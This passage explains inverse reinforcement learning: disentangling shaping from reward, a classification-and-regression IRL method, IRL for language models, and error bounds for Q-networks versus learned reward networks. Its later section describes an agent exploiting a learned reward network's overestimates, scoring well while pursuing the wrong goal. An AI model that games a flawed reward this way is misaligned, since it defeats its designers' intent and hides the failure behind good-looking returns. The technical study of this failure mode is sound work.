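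Fu and colleagues also tried to remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. They split the network into f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so that h can absorb any shaping and g can hold the reward. They proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its transitions meet a further condition. A reward for delivering coffee would break the first condition, unless g also received the reward machine's state.

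### Neural IRL in 2025 and 2026

When a learner alternates between updating a reward and training a policy, it may change the reward to explain a difference between the policy and the expert that exists only because the policy hasn't trained enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) completely avoids the inner problem of training a policy for each reward.

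The method builds on the same relationship as Cao and colleagues' formula, in which the expert's action probabilities and a value function v determine the reward. Suppose we fix the ambiguity by setting the reward for "do nothing", a₀, to zero in every state. The formula then gives

v(s) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s)

The learner first trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions, which gives π. It then starts with any guess for v, calculates the right-hand side for the recorded steps, fits a network to the results, and repeats. Finally, it puts π and v into the formula to get the reward. Each stage is ordinary supervised learning, so the learner doesn't need a simulator and doesn't have to train an agent.

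The logarithm turns small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions into large errors in reward. If the expert takes an action once in a thousand times and the classifier estimates twice in a thousand, the inferred reward is off by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when β is 1. An action the expert never takes has no finite reward, as Shehab and colleagues found with their mice.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word. The transitions are known exactly, because each action only adds to the text. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned language models with IRL on example answers and found that the output stayed more varied than with standard imitation, at similar task performance. More commonly, developers train a reward network on people's comparisons of answers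 and then train the language model to score well on it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat this as a form of IRL, although the data are judgements of behaviour rather than demonstrations.

### A wrong Q-network and a wrong reward network

The two kinds of error have the same worst-case limit on lost return. An agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of return if it acts on Q-values that are all within ε of their optimal values, or if it is optimal for rewards that are all within ε of the true ones. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.2.

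Suppose a Q-network overrates the route through the mail room. The agent takes that route, arrives late or not at all, and receives less reward than the network predicted. Training on those steps lowers the estimate. Even if training never fixes the network, anyone can see the low return and can check any episode by running its labels through the reward machine.

If a reward network overrates the mail room, the agent goes there and receives the high reward that the network assigns. Its return looks excellent, and better reinforcement learning only makes it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The agent also tends to find the network's worst mistakes. Suppose 10,000 situations are equally good, and the network's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent will seek out the situation the network rates highest, which will be overrated by about 0.39.

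Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL can correct some errors in the learned reward during training. If the agent keeps going to the mail room and the expert doesn't, the learner lowers the reward there. This correction stops once someone freezes the reward network and uses it to train an agent in another building, where there is no expert to compare with. In Memarian and colleagues' method, the environment provides a check by reporting whether the agent has completed the task.

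Learning from exploration is safe from this kind of error only if the policy trains on the environment's own rewards. The agents of Dewidar and Umili train on those rewards and use the learned machine only as memory, so a wrong machine can mislead them about what has happened without changing their goal.
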